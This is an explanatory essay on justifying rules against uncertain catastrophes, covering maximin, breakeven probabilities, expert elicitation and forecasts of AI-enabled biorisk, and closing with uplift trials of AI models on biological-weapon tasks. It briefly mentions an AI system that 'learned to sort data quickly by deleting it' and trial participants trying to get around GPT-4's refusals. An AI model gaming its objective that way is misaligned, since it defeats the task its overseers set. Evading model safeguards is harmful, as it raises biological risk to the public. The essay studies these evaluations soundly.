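Economists often add that maximin makes sense only for people who are infinitely afraid of risk. Sunstein thinks this is a mistake when there are no probabilities, because the objection assumes that people could weigh the odds but refuse to. He accepts that the objection is reasonable when the uncertainty is bounded. If a disaster's probability is somewhere between 0.02% and 0.05%, a rule requiring people to avoid it no matter what they give up is hard to defend.

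He himself thinks regulators can compare the sizes of the outcomes even when they can't compare the odds. He considers maximin most reasonable when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and avoiding it sacrifices little. If the worst cases are similar, he would choose an option with a far better best case. Where catastrophe is possible and waiting would be imprudent, he thinks strong protection is reasonable, even if it later proves excessive. The regulator still has to estimate the gains that protection would sacrifice, and for a new technology those may be as uncertain as the harm.

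### The breakeven probability

Breakeven analysis starts with the rule's cost and works out how likely the harm would have to be for the rule to be worthwhile. Let C be the cost of the rule, L the loss if the harm happens, p the probability of the harm without the rule, and r the share of that probability that the rule removes. The rule then lowers the probability by p × r, and its average benefit is p × r × L. The rule pays for itself when that benefit is at least C, so the breakeven probability is

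p* = C / (r × L)

Suppose a rule costs $500 million, the harm would cost $1 trillion, and the rule removes 10% of the risk. Then r × L is $100 billion and the break-even probability, p*, is 0.5%. A regulator who can't say whether the probability of harm is 2% or 20% can still justify the rule, because both are above 0.5%. If the plausible range runs from 0.01% to 5%, the calculation doesn't show whether the rule is justified, because the range includes values on both sides of 0.5%.

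The breakeven probability, p*, is calculated from the costs and r, so it contains no evidence that the harm will happen. It differs from a p-value, which is calculated from data and measures how easily chance could produce them if there were no effect. A p* of 0.5% does not mean that the danger is statistically significant or that its probability is 0.5%. The regulator can use that figure as the threshold when arguing about whether the harm is likely enough to justify the rule.

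Much of that argument should be about r. The table shows p* for the same $500 million rule under different assumptions.

| Share of the risk removed | Breakeven probability, loss of $1 trillion | Breakeven probability, loss of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5% |

Analysts can make almost any rule pass by assuming a large enough loss, or fail by assuming that the rule barely works. The cost estimate matters just as much, and it should include the benefits that the rule delays or prevents as well as companies' compliance spending. If those lost benefits came to $50 billion, p* in the first example would rise from 0.5% to above 50%. The cost and the probability must also cover the same period, so a rule that costs $500 million every year needs a probability of 0.5% every year.

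Break-even analysis works best when only one number is missing. In 2012 the Justice Department issued a rule against rape in prisons, at a cost of about $500 million a year. It couldn't predict how many rapes the rule would prevent, but it had an estimate that 260,000 occurred each year, and it used a survey to value preventing each one at about $310,000. It calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it prevented 1,671 rapes a year, about 0.6% of the total, so it needed to believe only that the rule would have a modest effect.

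Sunstein also applies the method to a rule meant to prevent a financial meltdown. If the rule costs up to $2 billion and a meltdown would cost at least $150 billion, the rule has to cut the probability of a meltdown by one in 75, or 1.3 percentage points, to be justified. He accepts that this may seem a lot for one rule. If a meltdown would cost $3 trillion, a cut of one in 1,500 would be enough, so whether the rule is justified depends on which estimate of the loss the agency believes.

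Breakeven analysis fails when the ranges of possible costs and benefits are too wide. Sunstein's example is a technology whose costs and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion or more, with no probabilities attached. Circular A-4 tells agencies to use "professional judgment" about effects they can't quantify, but Sunstein had already argued in 2014 that this doesn't help. An official's judgement, he wrote, risks being a "black box" that hides political commitments, and two officials with opposite hunches have no way to settle their disagreement. He compares such officials to baseball scouts who trusted their eye for talent and did worse than statisticians. He accepts that some judgement is inevitable, but would rather have agencies admit what they don't know, try to find out, and use maximin cautiously in the meantime. In the worst cases, he thinks they may have to choose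 without a reason, as if by tossing a coin, although US courts would normally find such a decision unlawful.

### Benefits without numbers

Agencies often describe a benefit in words instead and leave it out of the sum. *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (Masur and Posner, 2016) covers all 106 major rules (those with an economic effect of more than $100 million) that US agencies issued from 2010 to 2013. Agencies had fully quantified the costs and benefits of only two and partly quantified both for 48 others. The other 56 had no figure at all for the benefits, the costs or both.

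Chicago law professors Masur and Posner fear that this lets poor rules through, because nobody can check whether the unquantified benefits exceed the known costs. They also fear that it can block good rules. When EPA limited mercury from power stations, it estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year and the benefits of reducing mercury at about $5 million. The $5 million covered only harm to children whose mothers ate a lot of contaminated fish during pregnancy. EPA discussed damage to adults' hearts and immune systems at length but put no value on it. It estimated the rule's total benefits at $37 billion to $90 billion, mostly from reducing other pollutants. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency for ignoring costs when it decided to regulate, and Masur and Posner think the lopsided mercury figures influenced the justices.

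The survey doesn't show how many rules were bad. In 44 of the 48 rules with partial figures for both costs and benefits, the benefits agencies counted already exceeded the costs they counted. In three of the other four, a statute required the agency to act. The authors could not study rules that agencies abandoned, so their fear of under-regulation is also partly a guess.

*Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) gives a more recent figure from the White House budget office. Of 30 major rules the office reviewed in fiscal 2023, excluding those that mainly move federal money between recipients, 36.7% "did not quantify either costs or benefits". Literally, this means 11 rules quantified neither, but people also use the phrase for rules that lack either one. The two readings can give very different figures, because in Masur and Posner's sample 10% of the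 rules had neither figure and 53% lacked at least one.

Some economists would count any benefit without a number as zero. Robert Hahn, who did this for dozens of rules, argued that it gives agencies a reason to produce numbers and that any other figure would be arbitrary. Masur and Posner reply that zero is more arbitrary than an informed guess. They imagine a chemical that causes cancer in rats at huge doses. A few exposed people have developed cancer and some workers complain of headaches, but nobody has done a study. An experienced official thinks that each of the 100 workers has a 1% chance of dying from the chemical and that half of them will have ten headaches each. If a life is worth $6 million and avoiding a headache is worth $20, giving the workers masks would bring benefits of $6,010,000 at a cost of $1 million.

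In a breakeven analysis of the same case, an official would ask whether the chance of death is above about one in 600, ignoring the headaches and assuming the masks work perfectly. Masur and Posner consider that step pointless, because an official who answers yes must already have some figure in mind and should publish it. They think the agency should then test the figure after a year or five years, revise it, and repeal the rule if it no longer passes the cost-benefit test. They would let officials rely on intuition if they turn it into a number that others can check, which partly answers Sunstein's complaint about black boxes.

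They apply the same reasoning to statistically significant evidence. They think an official may reasonably doubt a single study that links cancer to a substance long experience suggests is harmless. They argue that one in twenty such studies will be wrong, which misreads the 5% significance level, but their conclusion holds where few of the substances tested are dangerous.

Their proposal depends on the official's 1% estimate. In a factory, experience can correct it, since headaches appear within weeks and cancers within years. An estimate of the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe is much harder to correct. Even if the official's estimate of 1% a year is right, there is a 95% chance that nothing will happen for five years, so five quiet years would be very weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

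### Applying these arguments to AI

The law professor Matthew Tokson defends maximin for AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), published on the legal website Lawfare. He was answering the computer scientists who write the blog AI Snake Oil, who had argued that forecasts of human extinction from AI are too speculative to justify restricting anyone's freedom. Tokson replies that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities. He cites a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. He argues that maximin justifies regulation if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe.

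Maximin doesn't support the kind of rule he has in mind. He praises SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, which the governor vetoed later that month. Such a law might make a catastrophe less likely, but it could not make one impossible. Extinction would still be the worst case with or without the law, and because maximin ignores probabilities, it would rank the two options equally. It would favour only a measure that removed the possibility of extinction, such as a ban that every country obeyed. Anyone who supports a modest law because it lowers the risk is therefore reasoning about probabilities.

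Tokson does this himself in the rest of the article. He argues that forecasters can estimate the chance that someone builds an AI more capable than people, the chance that its goals conflict with ours, and the chance that it then wipes us out, and multiply the three. He says they can draw on precedents such as programs that beat people at chess, a system that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it, and the many species that humans have driven extinct. If this works, the problem is no longer one of Knightian uncertainty, and breakeven analysis would suit it better than maximin.

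But multiplying the estimates multiplies their errors. Suppose the three estimates are 50%, 20% and 10%, which gives 1%. If each is twice as high as it should be, the true figure is about 0.1%, and if each is half as high as it should be, the true figure is 8%. The 0.5% threshold in the earlier example lies between those two figures. If we accept the experts' 10%, a $500 million rule against a $1 trillion harm needs to remove only 0.5% of the risk to break even. Tokson doesn't estimate how much of the risk SB 1047 or any other law would remove. A law could even increase the risk, for instance by pushing development towards less careful companies abroad. Tokson concedes that regulation would be unjustified if policymakers judged that the benefits it blocked were larger than the harms.

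Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks maximin is too crude when precaution is expensive, and prefers a less drastic rule called α-maxmin. It takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases, where α is the weight on the worst. Officials have to decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and how pessimistic to be. He likes the method because it needs only simple arithmetic and puts these value judgements in front of elected officials instead of hiding them in a technical model.

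For the reactor in the earlier table, allowing it scores (1 − α) × $100 billion − α × $1 trillion, which is positive only if α is below about 9%. For the pesticide, a ban scores better only if α exceeds 99.5%. This improves on maximin, which bans both. But with two outcomes, α enters the sum exactly as a probability of the worst case would, so an official who sets it at 20% will make the same choice as one who believes the disaster has a 20% chance. Farber describes α as a measure of pessimism and leaves its value to the people deciding. They must also judge which worst case is plausible, and for AI that is what people dispute. If officials count extinction as plausible, almost any α above zero may favour a ban, and if they don't, the rule may approve nearly everything.

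Farber also recommends robust decision making, a method from the research organisation RAND. Analysts run a computer model on hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, look for policies that do reasonably well in most of them, find the conditions in which those policies fail, and redesign the policies. They don't have to choose one forecast, but they do need a model that links policies to outcomes. Climate scientists have such models and can compare them with past temperatures. Analysts would have no such record for checking a model of how an AI law would affect the chance of a catastrophe, and they would still have to decide which assumptions to run.

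The 2003 guidance told agencies to present several scenarios when they could not give probabilities, but it hardly explained how to construct them or what to do with the results. The White House replaced it in 2023, and President Trump ordered its return in January 2025. Farber's more modest proposal is to have agencies explain how they chose their scenarios and methods, using a framework that many already know from environmental impact statements. Even a reader who rejected the agency's α could then see how the conclusion would change with a different one.

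The period an analysis covers can also decide its result. LawAI, the research institute that published Farber's paper, has asked the White House to require agencies to consider a rule's long-run effects and to set a minimum time frame. Economists usually discount future losses, counting them for less the later they occur. At 3% a year, a $1 trillion loss fifty years from now counts as about $228 billion today, and the breakeven probability in the earlier example rises from 0.5% to 2.2%. At 7%, the higher of the two rates in the 2003 guidance, it rises to about 15%. The choice of discount rate can therefore matter more than a large disagreement among experts about the danger.

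Disagreements about AI regulation are often about its costs. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article arguing that international law obliges states to regulate AI, quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now. He thinks regulation would slow progress that brings extraordinary benefits, and he would wait until regulators know more. The article answers with Sunstein's support for a large margin of safety against catastrophe, and reads Sunstein as asking only that governments choose the cheapest effective measures, without weighing costs against benefits. That reading fits badly with Sunstein's 2024 essay, which proposes a rough cost-benefit analysis of maximin and warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would sacrifice enormous gains in health and wealth. McGinnis needs an estimate too, since postponing a rule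 is wise only if the benefits of waiting outweigh the harm that might occur in the meantime.

The size of the loss is just as uncertain. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that cost-benefit analysis can sometimes favour precaution, because failures may spread between AI systems and the institutions that rely on them, and feedback can amplify the damage. This would raise L in the breakeven formula and lower p*. The size of the change would depend on how closely the systems are connected, and the paper leaves the study of specific settings to future work.

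## How reliable is expert judgement as a basis for rules?

Every method for justifying a rule against an unprecedented harm requires someone to estimate how likely the harm is. Chemical regulators rely on such judgement even when they have data. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) describes the case of trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent. Studies of exposed people imply cancer risks that differ by a factor of up to 100, and assessors have to judge which to use. Sunstein objects that such a judgement by an official is a black box. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists, partly meets this objection, because analysts record each estimate and can check some of them against facts.

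### Scoring the experts

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known version of structured expert judgement in the late 1980s. Scientists have used it to judge the danger from the volcano on Montserrat, and the World Health Organization has used it to study food-borne disease. An analyst recruits a panel, usually of 4 to 21 specialists, and asks them to estimate the quantity the regulator needs, which nobody can look up. The analyst also asks calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know.

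*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) describes a panel whose facilitator based the calibration questions on past changes in food prices. Each expert privately gave the facilitator their lowest plausible, highest plausible and best estimates for each kind of food. The researchers removed the experts' names before presenting their answers and weights.

In Cooke's method, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate of an uncertain quantity. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the low estimate, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one. The low and high estimates therefore mark a 90% range. Experts are well calibrated if their ranges contain the true value as often as they claim, here about nine times in ten.

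Suppose three experts each answer ten calibration questions by giving 90% ranges. If an expert is well calibrated, each true value has a 10% chance of falling outside the range, and the probability of exactly *k* misses is C(10, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(10−*k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from ten. The accuracy score in the table is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would have at least as many misses as the actual expert did. I made up the information scores, which are higher for narrower ranges.

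| Expert | Misses in ten | Accuracy score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 23% |
| B | 1 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 0.98 | 77% |
| C | 5 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.004 | 0 |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges and might sound the most authoritative in a meeting, but an expert whose ranges were as reliable as claimed would miss five or more true values only about once in 600 tries. The accuracy score is a p-value, and the analyst gives no weight to anyone who scores below a cut-off. Expert A's ranges always contain the truth but are too wide to be very informative, so Expert B gets the most weight. Cooke's full score is also lower for experts like A, whose ranges contain the truth too often, and it depends on whether the true values fall evenly on both sides of an expert's middle estimates.

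The analyst then blends the experts' whole distributions instead of averaging their figures. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes 48 specialists who estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The average of their middle figures was 533, while the middle of the blended distribution was close to the correct answer of 200.

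### Panels in other fields

Most individual experts fail tests of statistical accuracy. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third passed in 33 studies between 2006 and 2015.

Weighting experts by their scores seems to help, though less than early results suggested. In 45 older studies, Cooke's weights beat equal weights 44 times. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison judged the results by the same formula used to set the weights, which may have favoured Cooke's method. The comparison also used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) instead set the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted panel won in 26 of 33 studies,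 which would happen about once in a thousand times if weighting made no difference.

Cooke and colleagues extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and the weighted panel scored better overall in 42 because it gave narrower ranges. Its accuracy score on the held-back questions was slightly worse, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. For single best guesses, averaging the experts' middle figures produced errors typically 1.65 times as large as those of the weighted blend and 1.46 times as large as those of an unweighted blend. A regulator who cannot find good calibration questions can therefore get much of the improvement by asking experts for ranges and blending them with equal weights.

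Critics doubt that ten questions can separate good experts from bad ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. A ten-question test has low statistical power. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, a test at the 5% level, which requires four misses in ten, will detect the problem only about 35% of the time. But the differences between real experts are often much larger. When Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel, the shuffled panels almost never showed gaps as wide as the real ones, so some experts do judge uncertainty better than others.

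All this evidence comes from questions whose answers can be checked. The quantities that regulators ask about seldom become known, so experts' success on the calibration questions has to serve as a proxy for their accuracy on those quantities.

### Estimates of AI-enabled epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, has elicited forecasts of one of the gravest harms people fear from AI. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The researchers asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

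The researchers then described 13 capabilities that AI models might gain and asked how each would change the answer. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert's estimate for a world with such a model was 1.5%. Most participants did not expect one until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 could already do this by April 2025.

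Taken literally, the experts' figures imply that the risk was five times their main estimate. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that means 1,500 expected deaths a year rather than 300. But experts who learned that a model had passed so early might instead have decided that the test was easier than they had thought, or that passing it mattered less. A conditional forecast doesn't show which conclusion they would have drawn.

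The study also estimated how much safeguards would help, a figure most arguments about AI rules lack. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies stopped users from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. In the breakeven formula, this makes *r*, the share of the risk removed, about 68% for the two measures together, though nobody has tested that figure.

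*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI might raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 deaths a year on average. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six specialists and five superforecasters gave similar median estimates, but only after reviewing the report's argument, so their agreement is weaker support than a separate survey would be.

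### Forecasts that events have tested

In 2026 researchers could compare some of these expectations with the results of a trial in which beginners attempted laboratory tasks with and without AI models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the share of beginners who would complete all three main tasks. The median prediction for beginners with AI was 27%, and the result was 5.2%. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters the most accurate, with 16%, although the groups were too small for a firm ranking. After forecasters saw the results, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

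Forecasters expected too little of AI on a written test and too much of it in a laboratory. On more general measures of progress, they have mostly expected too little. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on four measures, and specialists gave 24.6%. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to extend the current trend.

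The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys a standing panel of 339 experts, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). One question concerns the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In spring 2026 the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Specialists who work on the measurements can also underestimate progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher found forecasts made in January much too conservative within weeks.

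The panel also gave a 20.4% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as Quanta Magazine reported. The forecast remains formally open because the question requires recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Some panellists may have given low figures because of that delay and others because they doubted AI, and the median doesn't show how many had each reason.

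In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), this did not count as restricting an initial release because both models had already been released. In the same survey, the estimated chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 62%.

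Regulators may soon be able to ask AI models for forecasts too. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that it could no longer find a statistically significant difference between several models and superforecasters on questions scored against actual events. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024.

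### Disasters nobody has listed

Expert elicitation works only if the analyst knows what to ask about. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can list the disasters that advanced AI might cause, let alone assign probabilities to them, so the problem is worse than Knightian uncertainty. They sort events into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those nobody has thought of yet. Analysts who study only past events tend to assume that the worst so far is the worst possible.

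Carpenter and colleagues' proposal builds on an exercise that US terrorism insurance law already requires. Insurers must estimate their losses from an attack that has never happened, in which a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. Under the proposal, an agency would write similarly detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, such as a terrorist using a model to design a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. Insurance underwriters would estimate each scenario's probability over a given period and the loss if it happened, and watch for real events that should change their estimates. The agency would combine the estimates, publish them with the scenario and then write the next scenario.

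As in insurance, the average yearly loss is the expected number of events a year multiplied by the average loss from each. Ten scenarios, each with an annual probability of 0.1% and a loss of $50 billion, add up to an average loss of $500 million a year. The scenarios must not overlap, or the same disaster will be counted twice. Carpenter and colleagues want the scenario writers and the underwriters to work independently, which should stop people who find a story gripping from also deciding how likely it is. They also want each story to show what could have prevented the disaster, to help identify possible safeguards.

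The Atlanta exercise is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it asks insurers mainly for losses. Insurers know how to value buildings and medical claims, but an AI scenario would also require a probability, and there are no claims records from which to estimate one. Each step added to a scenario also makes it more convincing but less likely, so underwriters would have to price the whole group of similar events and decide how broad that group is. Carpenter and colleagues support their procedure with a mathematical model, not a trial.

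### Which faults a better procedure can fix

Badly worded questions are the easiest fault to correct. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress in 2030, and at first reported the answers as the experts' probabilities for those outcomes. After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*.

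Better procedure can also reduce disagreement, though it shouldn't try to remove it all. On FRI's panel, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. When Parry and colleagues asked about a major outbreak, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, which is about as wide as the gap between OSHA and the industry over benzene. The range narrowed markedly once the forecasters had seen the trial's results and one another's estimates, though some of them may just have moved towards the group. The remaining disagreement is useful information. If a rule is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds 0.5%, a median forecast of 0.3% would favour rejecting it, but at least a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 1% or more.

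Officials may suspect that experts from AI companies play down the danger and that campaigners exaggerate it. Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between panellists from industry, academia and policy organisations. But their early questions were mostly about progress and adoption, where conflicts of interest may matter less than in questions about catastrophe. The choice of experts can also bias a result. The epidemic study recruited partly from workshops on AI and biosecurity, whose participants probably already took the risk seriously. Open Philanthropy, which has financed much of the research on AI risk, helped to fund the panel, and Carpenter acknowledges support from an affiliated fund. Organisers can disclose such ties and recruit more widely. Calibration questions help less, because an expert can answer them honestly and still slant the judgement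 that officials rely on.

Errors that experts share are harder to correct. Averaging the answers of 46 experts cuts the typical error to about a seventh if their errors are independent, but it doesn't reduce an error they all make for the same reason. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found that the record behind many AI forecasts depends heavily on a few sources, and that testers changed their benchmarks and methods over time. Organisers can look for experts who rely on different evidence, and scenario writers may think of dangers that a panel has missed, but neither approach is certain to find an error that everyone makes.

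No procedure can give experts feedback on events that hardly ever happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long-range, vague ones. In FRI's 2022 forecasting tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions that had resolved was almost unrelated to how likely they thought human extinction or other long-term disasters were, so a good record gave no reason to trust the optimists over the pessimists, or the reverse. Waiting would not settle the matter quickly either, because 20 years without a human-caused epidemic would be likely whether the annual risk were 0.3% or 1.5%.

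Organisers can instead ask experts about the steps that would lead to a disaster, such as test scores and laboratory results, which will be known within months or years. Experts have been wrong about those steps in both directions. A rule that relies on their estimates therefore needs a date by which officials must check the estimates against the results and revise the rule if the estimates were wrong.

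## What do inconclusive tests of AI models justify?

AI companies already base safety decisions on tests of their models, although many of the results are not statistically significant. The most direct tests are uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system's help. Several concern biological weapons, because companies fear that a model could give beginners help that once only specialists could offer.

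### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4, a large language model (LLM). Participants answered written questions about five stages of making a biological weapon, and graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of ten. The average mark for accuracy was higher with access to GPT-4, by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students.

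Neither gain was statistically significant, partly because the researchers made 50 comparisons between people with and without GPT-4, one for each combination of five measures, five tasks and two groups (biologists and students). If GPT-4 made no difference, testing each at the 5% level would still produce two or three false positives on average. The researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so a result needed a p-value below 0.1% if they counted all 50. According to a footnote, the difference in accuracy would have been significant if they had tested only total accuracy.

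The correction also makes false negatives more likely. With 25 people on each side, a single comparison at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is already fairly large. At the 0.1% level, the difference has to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects. It also argued, as Cranor did about chemicals, that when a test is meant to give early warning, a missed danger may be much worse than a false alarm.

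Readers disagreed about what the trial showed. The title of one online post, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, treats a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. OpenAI itself concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought even this might be an overstatement. He made the same criticism of RAND researchers, who tested only people's ability to plan an attack but concluded that language models do not increase the risk of one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates such trials, lists only 15 teams in RAND's comparison and a p-value of 0.64.

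Walsh's criticism of OpenAI is fair, because "at most" sets an upper limit that such a small trial could not establish. The students' result is especially hard to interpret because they used the ordinary version of GPT-4 and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals, while the biologists had a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students' smaller gain may reflect the safeguards as well as the model's knowledge.

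### Beginners in a laboratory

A good written answer does not show that someone could do the work. The research group Active Site tested that ability in the laboratory trial whose results forecasters had overestimated. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience took part over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

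Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The table also shows results for growing cells in culture, the task on which AI seemed to help most.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.76 |
| Succeeded at cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.06 |
| Succeeded at cell culture, those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.03 |

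The statistically significant result in the last row leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but removing people afterwards can undo that.

The trial had low power for its main outcome because far fewer people finished the core tasks than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. From the observed rates, they calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, so the trial would probably have missed an AI system that nearly doubled the number of beginners who succeeded.

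Hong and colleagues combined all five of the trial's tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a range of plausible effects and revises it using the data. This method can give the probability that an effect exists, although the answer depends on the starting assumptions. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure was between 0.74 and 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all was about 86%.

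The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. They also found that the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked within the tasks. A single early advantage could account for many of those leads, because someone who gets past an early step is more likely to reach the later ones.

The trial is inconclusive about a modest benefit, but it is fairly good evidence against a very large one, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025. People who were better at using AI might have gained more. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

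The result was also out of date soon after the trial ended. One of the researchers wrote in a post published by METR (2026) that four new leading models came out during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year and using quicker written tests in between. This would work only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it cannot do once it has published a model for anyone to download. The researcher also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards take months to develop.

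Later trials have not settled how much AI helps. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that on tasks done entirely on a computer, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, a clearly significant result (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The beginners with AI also did better than experts on three of the four task sets that experts had done without AI, and the models working alone often did better than the beginners using them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares this trial with Active Site's and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

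Other laboratory trials have been too small to add much. One compared five people with AI to five without, so a difference would be statistically significant only if it were at least as large as four successes against none.

### When a company cannot rule out a danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used before. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic science education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that Opus 4 could give this much help. But the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some related tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently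 from any model they had tried. Anthropic therefore "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards.

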